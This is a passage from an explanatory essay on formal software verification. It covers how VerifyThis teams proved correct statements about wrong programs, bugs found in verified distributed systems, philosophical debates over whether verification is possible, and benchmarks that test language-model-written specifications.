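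Ernst and colleagues also consider merging the interviews with the teams' presentations and letting participants vote or give scores. Together, participants know many more tools than two or three judges do, so a vote would dilute any one judge's preferences. But the voters would be competitors with their own tools to promote, and a tool used by several teams would start with an advantage. The 2019 organisers briefly considered merging the sessions, but not adding a vote. They kept the sessions separate because they thought this made judging more effective and let participants talk freely without the pressure of the competition.

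Another proposal is cross-validation, where one team tries to reproduce another's solution with its own tool and method. Ernst and colleagues suggest it because tools may fit their developers' habits too closely, not to correct for biased judges. If the second team succeeds, the approach probably doesn't depend on one tool or expert. The exercise might also expose a faulty specification, since the second team must understand it well enough to translate it. But if the team translates the fault too, both proofs will succeed. The judges would still have to decide whose solution was better.

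Any judge would find it hard to separate a team's experience from the quality of its tool. Huisman and colleagues discussed several ways to stop expert developers from dominating, including a ban on participants with a master's degree and a rule that experts must use an unfamiliar tool. They found all the options impractical and recommended that judges consider the team's experience and the tool's maturity. This may be fairer to beginners, but it gives the judges two more things to estimate.

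Giving teams a finished specification and asking for a program that provably meets it would do more than any other proposal to make counting meaningful. Ernst and colleagues mention this as a way to rely less on participants' creativity. Every team would then prove the same statement, although the tools' models would still differ. The organisers would also have to get the specification right themselves, and the contest would no longer test the teams' ability to do so.

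## How can a valid proof be about the wrong thing?

In one 2019 challenge, the organisers told teams which properties to prove. Three teams still wrote incorrect programs, and two of them proved some of the required properties without noticing the mistake.

### All nearest smaller values

The task was the easier half of the second challenge. For each position in a sequence, the program must find the nearest earlier position with a smaller value, which Dross and colleagues call the left neighbour. Positions count from 1, and 0 means there is no left neighbour. For the input 4 7 8 1 2 3 9 5 6, the correct output is 0 1 2 0 4 5 6 6 8. The eighth entry is 6 because the eighth value is 5, and the nearest smaller value before it is the 3 at position 6.

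If s is the input and left is the output, teams had to prove three properties for every position i:

- **Index:** left[i] < i.
- **Value:** if left[i] is a valid position, then s[left[i]] < s[i].
- **Smallest:** no value from position left[i] + 1 up to position i is smaller than s[i].

The organisers' algorithm uses a stack, a pile that the program can add to or remove from only at the top:

```
start with an empty stack
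for each position x, from left to right:
    as long as the stack has a top position t with s[t] ≥ s[x]:
        remove t
    if the stack is empty, left[x] is 0
    otherwise, left[x] is the top position, which stays on the stack
    put x on top of the stack
```

The program can safely discard t because x is nearer to every later position and its value is no larger, so x would be a better left neighbour wherever t could be one.

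Both teams using the prover Coq (since renamed Rocq) replaced the loops with recursive functions, and both made the same slip. Their programs found the left neighbour and then removed it from the stack as well. Here are the two versions on the example, with the stack as it stands before each step:

| Position | Value | Stack, correct version | Output | Stack, faulty version | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
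| 1 | 4 | empty | 0 | empty | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 2 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 9 | 4 5 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 5 6 7 | 6 | 7 | **0** |
| 9 | 6 | 4 5 6 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The faulty stack never holds more than one position, so the program only compares a value with the one immediately before it. At position 8 it discards the 9 and has nothing left, because it discarded the 3 one step earlier.

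The faulty output, 0 1 2 0 4 5 6 0 8, has the index property because every entry is less than its own position. It also has the value property, because each non-zero entry points to a smaller value. The wrong entry is 0, which isn't a valid position, so the value property doesn't apply to it. The output fails only the smallest property. Since left[8] = 0, that property requires that no value in positions 1 to 8 be smaller than 5, but 4, 1, 2 and 3 all are.

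A program that ignores its input and returns only zeros passes the same two tests, because zero is less than every position and the value property never applies. For this input, 7,560 different outputs made up of zeros and valid positions have the index and value properties, but only the correct one also has the smallest property. Even the three properties together leave a small gap if the program can return negative numbers, because −1 would satisfy them wherever 0 does. Other code that checks for 0 would then go wrong.

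Neither Coq team noticed its mistake. Both teams specified the index and value properties, and one, Jourdan-Mével, proved them. The proof was valid. Even with the extra removal, every non-zero entry is an earlier position whose value the program has just compared with s[x]. An attempt to prove the smallest property would have failed, but Dross and colleagues explain that the teams couldn't have expressed the invariant for it without passing more information through their functions.

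The Refiners, who won the competition, made a different mistake. They proved the index and value properties in Isabelle, but while revising their solution afterwards they realised that their program could never find a smaller value to the left of any element, so it was in effect the program that returns only zeros. When they corrected it, the old proof of the index property still worked, but the proof of the value property needed some new steps.

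Dross and colleagues count four teams that proved the "index" and "value" properties but not the "smallest" property. Two of them, Jourdan-Mével and The Refiners, had proved those properties about incorrect programs. The task description included the example above with its correct output, so running either program on that example would have exposed the mistake.

### Five kinds of failure

The simplest failure is a weak specification, such as one that includes the "index" and "value" properties but omits "smallest". Even all three properties together don't cover speed, so a proof of them would be equally valid for a slow program and a fast one. Team Heja mig ignored the stack and searched leftwards from each position, as the definition suggests. On a million values, this can take about 500 billion comparisons, whereas the stack version needs at most two million.

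A condition is vacuous if the situation it describes never arises. A statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. The Refiners' program had no left neighbours for their value property to apply to, so the property was true. Similarly, any program satisfies a specification with an impossible precondition.

A proof can also cover less than people think because of its simplifying assumptions. Team Eindhoven's limit of six elements is one example. In the matrix challenge, Team Coinductive Sorcery proved that two versions of the multiplication agree, but the proof relies partly on an unproved assumption that the grouping of additions doesn't matter. This is true of whole numbers but not of the floating-point numbers that computers normally use for fractions, where (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. In the nearest-smaller-values task,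 Team Sophie & Wytse specified the operation that removes the top of the stack but ran out of time to implement it. Such assumptions do no harm as long as everyone who relies on the proof knows about them.

The model in the proof may also differ from the real program. The Refiners represented parallel multiplication as a single process that handles the matrix entries in an arbitrary order, so no addition can get lost. In a real parallel program without locks, two threads can both read a total of 0. If one adds 3 and the other adds 5, the final total is 3 or 5 instead of 8. Team Eindhoven saw a similar risk in its own solution to this challenge. It had proved that two implementations gave the same result, and said that with more time it would have checked that they worked as expected.

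Finally, a team can misread the requirement. In the segment challenge, rising and falling segments don't have to alternate. For example, 6 3 4 2 5 3 7 splits into 6 3 | 4 2 | 5 3 | 7, where no segment rises. A couple of teams assumed that the segments must alternate. Team Viper changed the algorithm to force them to, which complicated its specification, and it didn't finish the proof. If it had, the checker would have accepted the proof, because the program and the specification would have contained the same misunderstanding.

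### Bugs in verified distributed systems

Mistakes also occur in verification projects that don't have the time pressure of VerifyThis. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that researchers had built and verified: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each coordinates servers that keep copies of the same data and has between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code. The study took more than eight months and found 16 bugs.

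| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | The server assumes that one read returns a client's whole request |
| Verification tools | 3 | The build tool overlooks a crash of the prover |
| Specification | 2 | The specification allows the server to carry out a repeated request twice |
| Distributed protocols, the verified core | 0 | – |

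Most of the shim-layer bugs were mismatches between the model and reality. The proofs assumed, for instance, that the network or disk behaved in a certain way, but the code around the verified core didn't ensure this. Verdi's server deleted its old backup of the data before safely writing the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment lost both. Verdi also crashed in code generated from a verified function, whose proof did not cover memory use. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function called itself so many times that it ran out of memory.

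One of the two specification bugs was in IronFleet. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and a server that acts on both copies of a request to add 1 to a counter will wrongly add 2. IronFleet's server discarded repeated requests, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the feature, and the altered server still passed verification.

IronFleet's developers agreed that the specification had this gap but didn't consider it a bug. They had known about it and pointed out that the application running on the servers could filter out repeats. The specification was meant to guarantee linearizability, which roughly means that the group of servers behaves like one server handling one request at a time. They didn't think this required ignoring repeats. They responded by adding a comment to the code. No proof could settle this disagreement,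 because both sides accepted all the formal facts and differed only over what users should be able to expect.

The other specification bug was a vacuous check in one of Chapar's example applications. In the application, one user uploads a photo and then posts a message saying it is there. Anyone who sees the message should also be able to see the photo, so the program should have checked that the photo wasn't empty. By mistake it checked the message instead, after it had already established that the message said "Uploaded", so the check could never fail.

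The bugs in the verification tools were of another sort, because there the tool could report success without any valid proof. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's output too early and missed the notice that the prover had crashed. It then accepted any program, even one that asserted a plain falsehood. The software package also contained mismatched libraries that made the prover crash, so a user could run into both bugs at once. (The table follows the study's list of bugs. Its text mentions four tool bugs in one place.)

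The zero in the last row is good evidence for verification. Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol bugs and found none, whereas users of four unverified systems reported 12 within a year. The unverified systems are much larger and have far more users, so the bug counts aren't directly comparable. But a plausible explanation for the zero is that an error in verified code survives only if the specification or the verifier has a fault in the matching place. The Coq teams' extra removal survived because their proofs omitted the one property it violated.

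The count of two specification bugs is probably too low. Most shim-layer bugs crashed or froze a server, which testing can detect. Neither specification bug made the existing servers misbehave, so someone had to suspect the gap before looking for it. The sample is also just three research prototypes, which are now about ten years old.

### Why adequacy is not a theorem

A proof can't establish that a specification is adequate, because proofs relate formal statements to each other and an intent isn't a formal statement. Someone could formalize the intent as a reference specification and prove that a team's specification is equivalent to it. But this would show that the team's specification is adequate only if the reference specification is too, which again depends on whether it matches the intent.

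A reference specification therefore moves the judgement from the team to whoever writes it. The organisers wrote the three properties in the nearest-smaller-values task, so they were responsible for the gap that made −1 possible.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made this argument before most of the tools in the competition existed, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), a widely read attack on program verification. They point out that a requirement is informal and a program is formal. Somebody has to get from one to the other, and "the transition itself must necessarily be informal". They open with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser to anyone who offers a precise definition in place of a vague intuition: "How do you intend to show that they are the same?"

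De Millo and colleagues didn't reject verification for this reason, since they had no objection to informal steps. Their main complaint was that nobody would read the proofs. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues discuss it, reprove it and use it, but no one would do this for 20,000 lines of tedious formal logic. They also predicted that an automatic verifier would never accept a real-life program. The verified systems in the 2017 study count against that prediction, even though they are prototypes. The complaint about unread proofs is weaker too, because a proof checker can verify them. People still have to read the specification, though, and public criticism would now be most useful there.

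Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist known for his work on distributed systems, replied the same year in a *Letter to the Editor*. He later wrote that the paper made some excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions. In his view, it presented a choice between ignoring verification and believing in an unrealistic version that only the most naive enthusiasts advocated.

De Millo and colleagues also argued that proving a program meets its specification is valuable only if people arrived at the program and the specification independently. In practice, when the two disagree, engineers change one to fit the other. Each change may be sensible, but a team under pressure can also drop a property it can't prove, and the checker will still accept the proof of the remaining properties.

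Moving the judgement can still help, because some texts are easier to judge than others. Heja mig's slow program follows the definition of a left neighbour almost word for word. A proof that the stack version always gives the same output would let a reader ignore the stack and check only the slow program. The reader would still have to decide whether the "nearest smaller value to the left" is the right thing to compute.

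### Fetzer and the physical machine

The dispute resumed when the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that program verification is impossible even in theory. His argument concerns the link between a program and a physical computer, while the argument above concerned the link between a specification and an intent. In his view, people can verify an algorithm by deduction because it is a logical structure, but a program causes events in a real machine, and no deduction can guarantee how a physical object will behave.

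In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the mathematician and philosopher Jon Barwise reviewed the angry responses. One group of critics replied that the gap between a physical circuit and its mathematical description is too small to matter, and that insisting on it would rule out all of physical science. Others thought a correctness proof was only evidence that a program would run correctly. Barwise noticed that these defenders had quietly given up the older claim that pure deduction could establish everything a program does.

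He himself saw verification as a form of applied mathematics. Its theorems are about a model, and usually no one can prove that a model fits the world. People can still have good reasons to trust one, and he thought the models of computers used in verification were better than most. He warned against confusing the model with the thing it represents.

Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, gives a shorter answer in *Fetzer* (2019), a post to a mailing list. He observes that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", one step of logic proves that the program meets it. This shows that verification is possible, but the specification is as vacuous as one can be, since every program satisfies it.

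Programmers rarely plan for hardware or compiler failures, and people who verify security systems typically assume that the encryption is unbreakable. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, argues in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025) that someone must deal with every such assumption, though not necessarily by formal verification.

This answers Fetzer reasonably well, but it is less reassuring about whether a specification matches the intent behind it. Every program that runs on a type of processor helps to test the model of that processor. A specification written for one new program has no such history of testing, and its first real test may come when a user complains.

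### Standard properties, specified once

One reply to the adequacy argument is that it hardly matters in practice, because most of what people want from programs is standard. Programs shouldn't crash or read memory that isn't their own, and a sorting function should sort. Experts could specify each property carefully once, and everyone else could reuse the result. Fonseca and colleagues call reuse one of two important ways to increase confidence in specifications, and expect it to happen naturally as verification spreads.

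Reusing specifications would supply the social process that De Millo and colleagues thought verification lacked. They wrote that people trust a theorem more after others have used it without finding contradictions, and a specification that many projects rely on gets the same kind of scrutiny.

Even standard properties are easy to state incompletely. A sorting program that always returns an empty list produces sorted output, so the specification must also require the output to contain exactly the input's elements. The 2019 organisers listed this as a separate task in the sorting half of their first challenge. Once experts have noticed such a gap, others can reuse the corrected specification, but someone still has to decide whether the property suits the program at hand. Linearizability is one of the most standard properties of distributed systems, yet the people who verified IronFleet and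 those who studied it understood it differently.

De Millo and colleagues had already explained the limits of reuse. They agreed that the specifications of algorithms are short, general and stable for decades, as are those of most VerifyThis challenges. But the specifications of working systems can be as long as the systems themselves, and they change daily. De Millo and colleagues gave the example of the French national railway's payroll, which had more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and one for going downhill.

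A verified payroll program could reuse specifications for its sorting, arithmetic and database. Fonseca and colleagues concede that even when each layer is proved against the one below, whether the "top-most specification" is correct remains an open question. The railway's top-most specification would include the 3,000 pay rates, and only someone who knows the pay agreements could tell whether the rates were right.

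## What did the long-term challenges produce without a time limit or a ranking?

Onsite challenges are mostly short algorithms with stable requirements. In August 2019, the organisers added a second format to find out whether verification also works on a real system. It gave groups about six months and had no ranking. Huisman, Monti and colleagues argue in *The VerifyThis Collaborative Long Term Challenge* that a contest with a strict time limit can't show whether the tools suit software of industrial size. They add that it encourages competition between research groups that already develop their tools in isolation and that could instead use one tool's strengths to make up for another's weaknesses. The organisers hoped, for example, that one group would prove a system's protocol correct and another would prove that a program follows the protocol.

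The Verification Grand Challenge was a precedent for the long-term challenges. In 2003, the computer scientist Tony Hoare called for a verifying compiler, which would check that a program is correct while translating it for the machine. The effort led to a shared repository of verified software. Mondex, an electronic cash system on smart cards, became a shared case study without being designed as one. Researchers published a formal specification of it in the notation Z in 2000, and Huisman and colleagues list solutions in Z, KeY, KIV and Alloy. Other groups working on Mondex could start from that specification, whereas VerifyThis gave participants requirements in ordinary language.

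The organisers wanted an open-source program in real use that people could understand quickly and divide into parts. They rejected the distributed computing libraries Hadoop and Thrill because it was unclear what anyone would want to prove about them, and the cryptography library Bouncy Castle partly because cryptographic algorithms are hard to specify. The system they chose was therefore easier to specify than many others, so success with it wouldn't show that groups can specify any real system.

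### HAGRID, 2019–2020

To send someone an encrypted email, you need their public key, which you can look up in a public directory called a key server. The old server for the encryption standard OpenPGP let anyone upload any number of keys for any address. Attackers could trick senders into using the wrong key, or attach so many large keys to an address that email programs couldn't cope. HAGRID, the replacement, has about 6,000 lines of code in the language Rust, not counting libraries. It has four main operations:

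- **Get** returns a key for an exact email address.
- **Add** registers a request to store a key for an address and creates a secret code, which the server emails to that address.
- **Delete** does the same for a request to remove a key.
- **Confirm** carries out the request when the user submits the code.

Groups could verify the Rust program, write their own version or study an abstract model. The organisers' description of the operations has gaps. The sentences about what "add" does if the address and key are already in the database, or already awaiting confirmation, break off halfway.

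Huisman, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *VerifyThis Long-term Challenge 2020*, collected contributions from five teams with 13 members in total.

| Team | Main tool | What the team examined | Which code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dross, Kanig and Moy | SPARK | Runtime errors, effects of the operations, termination | New server in a subset of Ada, with proofs for 500 of 1,300 lines |
| Diverio, Lourenço and Marché | Why3 | The same | New server, partly in unverified OCaml |
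| De Gouw, Ulbrich and Weigl | KeY | The same | Two new Java versions, of 69 and 146 lines |
| Ernst and Rieger | ScalaCheck, a random testing tool | Whether users can find uploaded keys, and whether unconfirmed information leaks | A Scala model, with some tests on the real server |
| Ernst, Murray and Tiwari | SecC | Whether unconfirmed information leaks | An abstract model, with the proof unfinished |

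None of the proofs is about the original Rust code. Only Ernst and Rieger's tests ran against the real server, and their preliminary results showed nothing odd.

The proofs were fairly easy. Automatic provers did almost all the proof work for the Why3 team, and the smaller KeY version needed no manual steps, while the larger one needed 89. But the teams had simplified the problem a lot. The KeY team used whole numbers in place of email addresses and keys. The SPARK server keeps its data in memory and loses it all when it is switched off. The Why3 server handles one request at a time. The challenge had removed the 90-minute limit, but researchers' time was still scarce, and the Why3 developers said they had few people to work on the project.

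The KeY team also tried to make confirmation codes expire. It gave up because a code could be valid at the moment the precondition describes but expire before the program reads the clock.

To make the SPARK server prototype easier to set up, the team displayed the confirmation link in the browser instead of emailing it. This defeats the purpose of HAGRID, because anyone could publish a key under somebody else's address, even though every verified procedure would still meet its specification. The team noted that a production version would have to change this.

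### Do two of the specifications describe the same server?

The SPARK and KeY teams both finished their proofs and worked from the same informal requirements. In the SPARK specification, the database is a collection of key–address pairs. The procedure that confirms an addition reports success or failure, and its postcondition has two cases:

- **Success:** the code belongs to an earlier request to add a key. The requested pair is in the database, all the old pairs are still there, and nothing else is new.
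- **Failure:** the database is unchanged.

The larger KeY version maps each address to a single key. The smaller version can also store only one confirmed key per user.

Suppose a user's address already has one key, and she confirms a second. If the SPARK server reports success, it must keep both. The KeY server can't hold both, so it must either refuse the new key or lose the old one. The organisers' requirements match SPARK's behaviour, since they say existing entries must stay unchanged and "get" may return any of an address's keys.

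Now suppose she asks to add a key and then, before confirming, asks to delete another. The smaller KeY version cancels the pending addition, so her first code stops working. Under the requirements printed with the proceedings, a deletion request preserves all pending confirmations. The KeY team wrote that both its versions meet the requirements. However, the printed text dates from June 2020, after the submissions, and the organisers had warned that it might change.

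The SPARK postcondition also allows the server to refuse the first code, but only because it allows the server to refuse any code. A server that always reports failure and never changes its database satisfies both cases. Some of the 2015 onsite solutions had the same weakness.

So the two specifications describe different servers, and neither can simply replace the other. Restricting both to one key per address would cover less than HAGRID does. The proofs are also about different programs in different languages. Even a shared specification language wouldn't fully solve this. Huisman and colleagues point out that tools for the Java specification language JML differ in how they verify the same specifications.

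It might be easier to combine a proof about what the server does with one about what it reveals. In Ernst, Murray and Tiwari's model, the server stores a key as soon as someone uploads it and hides each address in it until the address's owner confirms. The SPARK server stores a key–address pair only on confirmation. If the SPARK database corresponds to the confirmed pairs in the other model, an upload changes neither and a confirmation adds a pair to both. Somebody would still have to prove that the two models match for every operation.

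They would also have to decide what deletion means. Ernst and Rieger's model, on which the other security team built, keeps every uploaded key, including the addresses in it. The organisers' privacy task requires that nobody can retrieve deleted information, which this model could satisfy. However, the organisers also give a stricter example, in which the server keeps no information about a deleted address. Only someone who knows why users want deletion can choose between the two requirements.

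The reuse of the Scala model was the clearest case of one submission building on another, and Gidon Ernst was on both teams. Huisman and colleagues report that participants used the mailing list less than expected and that no new collaborations across different approaches began during the challenge. More than 30 people attended the online meeting in April 2020, where they agreed that the deductive specifications could use the same record of past requests as the security tests.

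### The discussion of specification languages

In November 2020, the organisers held an online discussion about what an ideal specification language would need, using HAGRID as the example. In the slides, *The Long-term Challenge*, Huisman, Monti and colleagues (2020) ask whether preconditions and postconditions suit such a server at all, and whether one language can cover every aspect or each needs its own. Another question was why people rarely use formal specifications in practice.

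The first of these questions matters because a postcondition describes one call, while some requirements concern the order of many calls. A rule such as "a code works only once" needs a record of earlier calls. Model checkers let users describe the permitted sequences directly, but connecting that description to the details of a program is harder.

The discussion didn't settle the matter. According to the VerifyThis *Timeline*, the organisers held another meeting on specification languages in June 2021, began a series of talks on contract languages in 2024, and scheduled another talk for October 2025.

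### Casino, 2021–2023

The next system was much smaller. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers money. In Ahrendt, in *Smart Contracts are not contracts and not smart*, the contract runs a guessing game:

1. The operator puts money in a pot, chooses a secret number and publishes its hash, a scrambled form that others can check but can't easily reverse. An even number means heads and an odd number means tails.
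2. A player bets up to the amount in the pot and guesses heads or tails.
3. The operator reveals the number. A winning player gets back twice the bet, and a losing bet goes into the pot.

Wolfgang Ahrendt deliberately put security bugs in the contract. He also removed a time limit that protected players, so an operator who has lost can refuse to reveal the number and leave the bet locked in the contract.

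Participants took many approaches. Jonas Becker and Paula Herber, for example, modelled the game in Uppaal, a model checker for systems with time limits, and included the missing time limit. They looked for re-entrancy, where the recipient of a payment is a program that calls the contract again before the first call has finished. They found that a player could claim the same timeout twice and push the pot below zero. They then added a flag that blocks any call while another is running, and used Uppaal to verify that this prevents the attack in their model.

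Others worked on the program or on new ways to specify it. Jonas Schiffl contributed a version verified with solc-verify. VerifyThis' *Finalisation of the Casino Example* (2023) records the final meeting in February 2023, where Marco Eilers and Alex Summers presented a specification that distinguishes holding money from owning it. Franck Cassez presented a Dafny version that models outside calls and the limited computation budget of a blockchain program. The discussions also prompted *A Hoare Logic with Regular Behavioral Specifications* (Ernst, Knapp and Murray, 2022), which adds permitted sequences of events to preconditions and postconditions and so addresses part of the problem raised by HAGRID.

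Two proofs from outside the meetings show how much the choice of properties matters. Utting and Kent (2021), in *Verification of a Smart Contract for a Simple Casino*, verified a version of the contract that predates the VerifyThis discussions. The written rules for that version promise a winner 1.8 times the bet, but the program pays twice the bet. With a fair coin, the casino would keep an average of 10% of each bet under the written rules and nothing under the program. Utting and Kent noticed this but verified the program's payout. They also found that one method's specification returned only the original bet, so they changed it to twice the bet to match another method. This made the specifications consistent with each other, but not with the written rules.

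Ahmed and Marmsoler (2025), in *Isabelle/Solidity*, verified a version of the VerifyThis contract that pays winners nothing. When a player wins, it executes these steps:

```
pot = pot - bet
bet = 0
send the player bet * 2
```

By the last line, bet is 0, so the player receives 0. Ahrendt's version pays the player before clearing the bet. Updating the records before sending money is a common defence against re-entrancy, which may explain the change, but then the program has to save the amount of the bet before clearing it.

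The proof is valid because the specification doesn't mention the payout. Its invariant requires the contract to hold at least as much money as the pot, plus the bet while a game is running, and the bet to be no larger than the pot. The postconditions cover only which stage the game has reached. Suppose the pot is 10 and a player bets 4, so the contract holds 14. When she wins, the pot drops to 6 and she should receive 8. Instead, the contract still holds 14, which satisfies the invariant because 14 is at least 6. *Theory Casino*, the copy of the proof published in the Archive of Formal Proofs, has the same order of steps.

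Utting and Kent's specification would have exposed the mistake. It required the contract's money to equal the pot whenever there is no bet, and 14 doesn't equal 6. It also specified the payout. Ahmed and Marmsoler could have borrowed either property, although the equality is too strict for a real blockchain, where people can force money into a contract without calling its functions. Their proof had modest goals because it was a demonstration of a tool, but it appeared two years after the final Casino meeting, when several other specifications of the game were available.

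### Memcached, from 2023

The third challenge began in April 2023. In *2nd VerifyThis Long-term Challenge*, Ernst and Weigl propose a verified drop-in replacement for memcached, a program that Google, Amazon and other large companies use to keep frequently used data in memory so that websites respond faster. Groups could instead describe memcached's behaviour formally or verify parts of the original C code.

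A memcached user stores a value under a key, usually with an expiry time, and requests it later. Memcached may discard an entry early when it runs short of memory, so a specification can't promise that every unexpired value is available. But if the specification allows the program to discard entries at any time, a cache that immediately discards everything satisfies it. Ruling this out requires defining when memory is short enough to discard an entry, which depends on details that a simple specification would normally leave out.

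The organisers supplied two executable versions, in Python and Java, and warned that both might be incomplete or differ from memcached. They planned to close the challenge at a conference in autumn 2024. The challenge seems to have produced very little. VerifyThis lists one online discussion after the launch, in January 2024, and then the talks on contract languages. It lists no verified replacement for memcached and no verified part of the original. Groups may have published work elsewhere, but the challenge has no documented set of solutions like those for HAGRID and Casino.

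### Finishing and comparing

More time helped teams finish smaller versions of a real system, but no one verified HAGRID's own code. The memcached challenge suggests that an open-ended schedule can also make it easier not to finish.

Entries in the long-term challenges were harder to compare than onsite ones, because teams also chose which properties to examine, which program to use and what to simplify. Onsite teams at least attempt the same tasks, and judges can ask each of them about missing cases. Without a ranking, nobody had to decide whether a proof about a small Java server was worth more than tests of the real one, but the judges of a prize would have to.

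## How far can a machine test whether a specification is right?

Language models can now write formal specifications in large numbers, and researchers have built automatic tests to separate good ones from bad. These tests cannot prove that a specification is adequate, but one counterexample is enough to show that it is wrong, and a machine can try far more cases than a judge can in a 30-minute interview.

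### Soundness and completeness

Most of the tests compare a candidate specification with something the testers already trust. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a reference specification. It defines the candidate as sound if every program that satisfies it also satisfies the reference, and complete if every program that satisfies the reference also satisfies the candidate. An unsound specification is therefore too weak, while an incomplete one rejects good programs.

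Let P and Q be the reference's precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ the candidate's. For every input x and output y:

| | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | P(x) implies P′(x) | P′(x) implies P(x) |
| Postcondition | P(x) and Q′(x, y) imply Q(x, y) | P(x) and Q(x, y) imply Q′(x, y) |

The implications for preconditions run the opposite way because a precondition that allows more inputs gives the program more work. Take a program that removes the element at position k from an array, with positions counted from 0. The reference requires k to be less than the array's length. For an array of five elements, a candidate that requires k < 4 is unsound, because a program could satisfy it and still fail at position 4. A candidate that allows k < 6 is incomplete, because it demands an answer for position 5, which doesn't exist. (Some researchers use the two words the other way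 round for preconditions.)

Sorting shows how a postcondition can be complete but unsound. Suppose the input is 3 1 2. Of the 27 possible outputs of length three made from the values 1 to 3, only 1 2 3 is right.

| Postcondition | Outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The output is sorted | 10 | 17 of 26 (65%) |
| The output is a permutation of the input | 6 | 21 of 26 (81%) |
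| Both | 1 | 26 of 26 (100%) |

All three postconditions accept the right answer, so a test that uses only right answers can't distinguish them. Testing wrong answers shows that "sorted" also accepts 1 1 1, and that "permutation" also accepts the unsorted input.

### Right and wrong outputs

In VERINA, each of the 189 tasks comes with a description in ordinary language, a program, a specification in Lean and a set of tests. The median task has five right cases and 12 wrong ones, which Ye and colleagues made by altering right cases until they broke the precondition or the postcondition. To check a candidate for soundness, say, the evaluator goes through these steps:

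1. A language model tries to prove the implication in the table for all inputs. A successful proof settles the matter.
2. Without a proof, the evaluator checks the implication on the test cases, and Lean generates further values where it needs them. A counterexample shows that the candidate is unsound.
3. If the candidate passes every test, the verdict is only that it might be sound. Lean can't evaluate a few complicated conditions, and the verdict for those is "unknown".

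According to *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), the proof attempt is rarely conclusive, so most verdicts rest on tests. *VERINA* appeared at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, but its results date from 2025. The best model then, OpenAI's o3, wrote a sound and complete specification in 52.3% of single attempts, compared with 72.6% for correct code and 4.9% for proofs.

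The result depends heavily on which wrong outputs the testers choose. In the sorting example, changing one value at a time in the right answer, 1 2 3, gives six wrong outputs. "Permutation" rejects all six, while "sorted" rejects only 3 2 3 and 1 2 1. Reordering the right answer instead gives five wrong outputs, and "sorted" rejects all of them while "permutation" rejects none.

Testing a specification against all 26 wrong outputs for the input 3 1 2 wouldn't be enough to show that it is right. The postcondition "the output is sorted, has the same length as the input and contains the same values" rejects all of them and accepts only 1 2 3. But for the input 2 1 2 it accepts the wrong output 1 1 2 as well as the correct 1 2 2, because it doesn't count how often each value occurs. To find this error, someone has to think of testing an input with a repeated value.

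Competitors on the programming site Codeforces can "hack" each other's solutions by submitting an input that breaks a program that had passed the official tests. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) turned these hacks into tests for specifications. Their 581 tasks use Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. A Verus specification is normally a logical statement that can't run, so they extended a tool that translates it into a program that returns yes or no for a given input and output. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test in 77.8% of tasks, and the other frontier models did so in 51.1% to 57.8%. Scores fell steadily with more tests, and the hacks exposed faults that the official tests had missed, so the 77.8% is probably an overestimate.

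Codeforces problems come with years of accumulated tests, but most new programs don't. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) presents a method for generating tests from a program's description alone. A language model writes inputs for each requirement, and a reference program produces the correct outputs. If nobody provides a reference program, a language model writes that too. If the model misreads the description, the expected outputs can be wrong, and a specification with the same misreading would pass.

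*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) uses another shortcut. For each wrong case, a language model predicts whether the specification accepts it. If the model predicts acceptance, it tries to write a formal proof, which would confirm that the specification is too permissive. If it predicts rejection, it doesn't attempt a proof, because rejection can be harder to prove. An incorrect prediction of rejection therefore lets a weak specification through.

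### Mutated programs

Testers can also produce wrong outputs by adding a small bug, such as a wrong loop bound, to a correct program. They then check whether the specification rejects the output of the altered program, called a mutant. Fonseca and colleagues did something similar by hand when they disabled IronFleet's filter for repeated requests.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that must find the last position where a list drops, or return −1 if it never does. In the list 6 0 1 2 3, counting from 0, the only drop is at position 1. One mutant stops its search just before that position and returns −1. A language model's most common specification accepts the mutant because it allows −1 whether or not there is a drop. The "index" and "value" properties in the 2019 contest had the same gap, because they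 allowed a program to always return 0.

This kind of gap is common. Dai and colleagues cite an earlier study of specifications that GPT-5 wrote for simple Python exercises. Of the specifications that accepted the correct program, only 39.5% rejected every mutant.

Mutants resemble real mistakes more closely than random outputs do, provided the testers choose realistic bugs. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, stresses that mutations should reflect errors that people, and increasingly AI systems, make. However, the method also treats the original program as correct. If that program gave the auction's tied lot to the wrong bidder, a specification with the right rule for ties would reject its output and be marked as faulty, while a specification that ignores ties would pass.

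### Contradictory and vacuous conditions

A solver can often determine whether any input satisfies the precondition and whether any output can satisfy the postcondition. If either answer is no, the specification is useless whatever the program is for. A related check is to write a program that does as little as possible and see whether it meets the specification.

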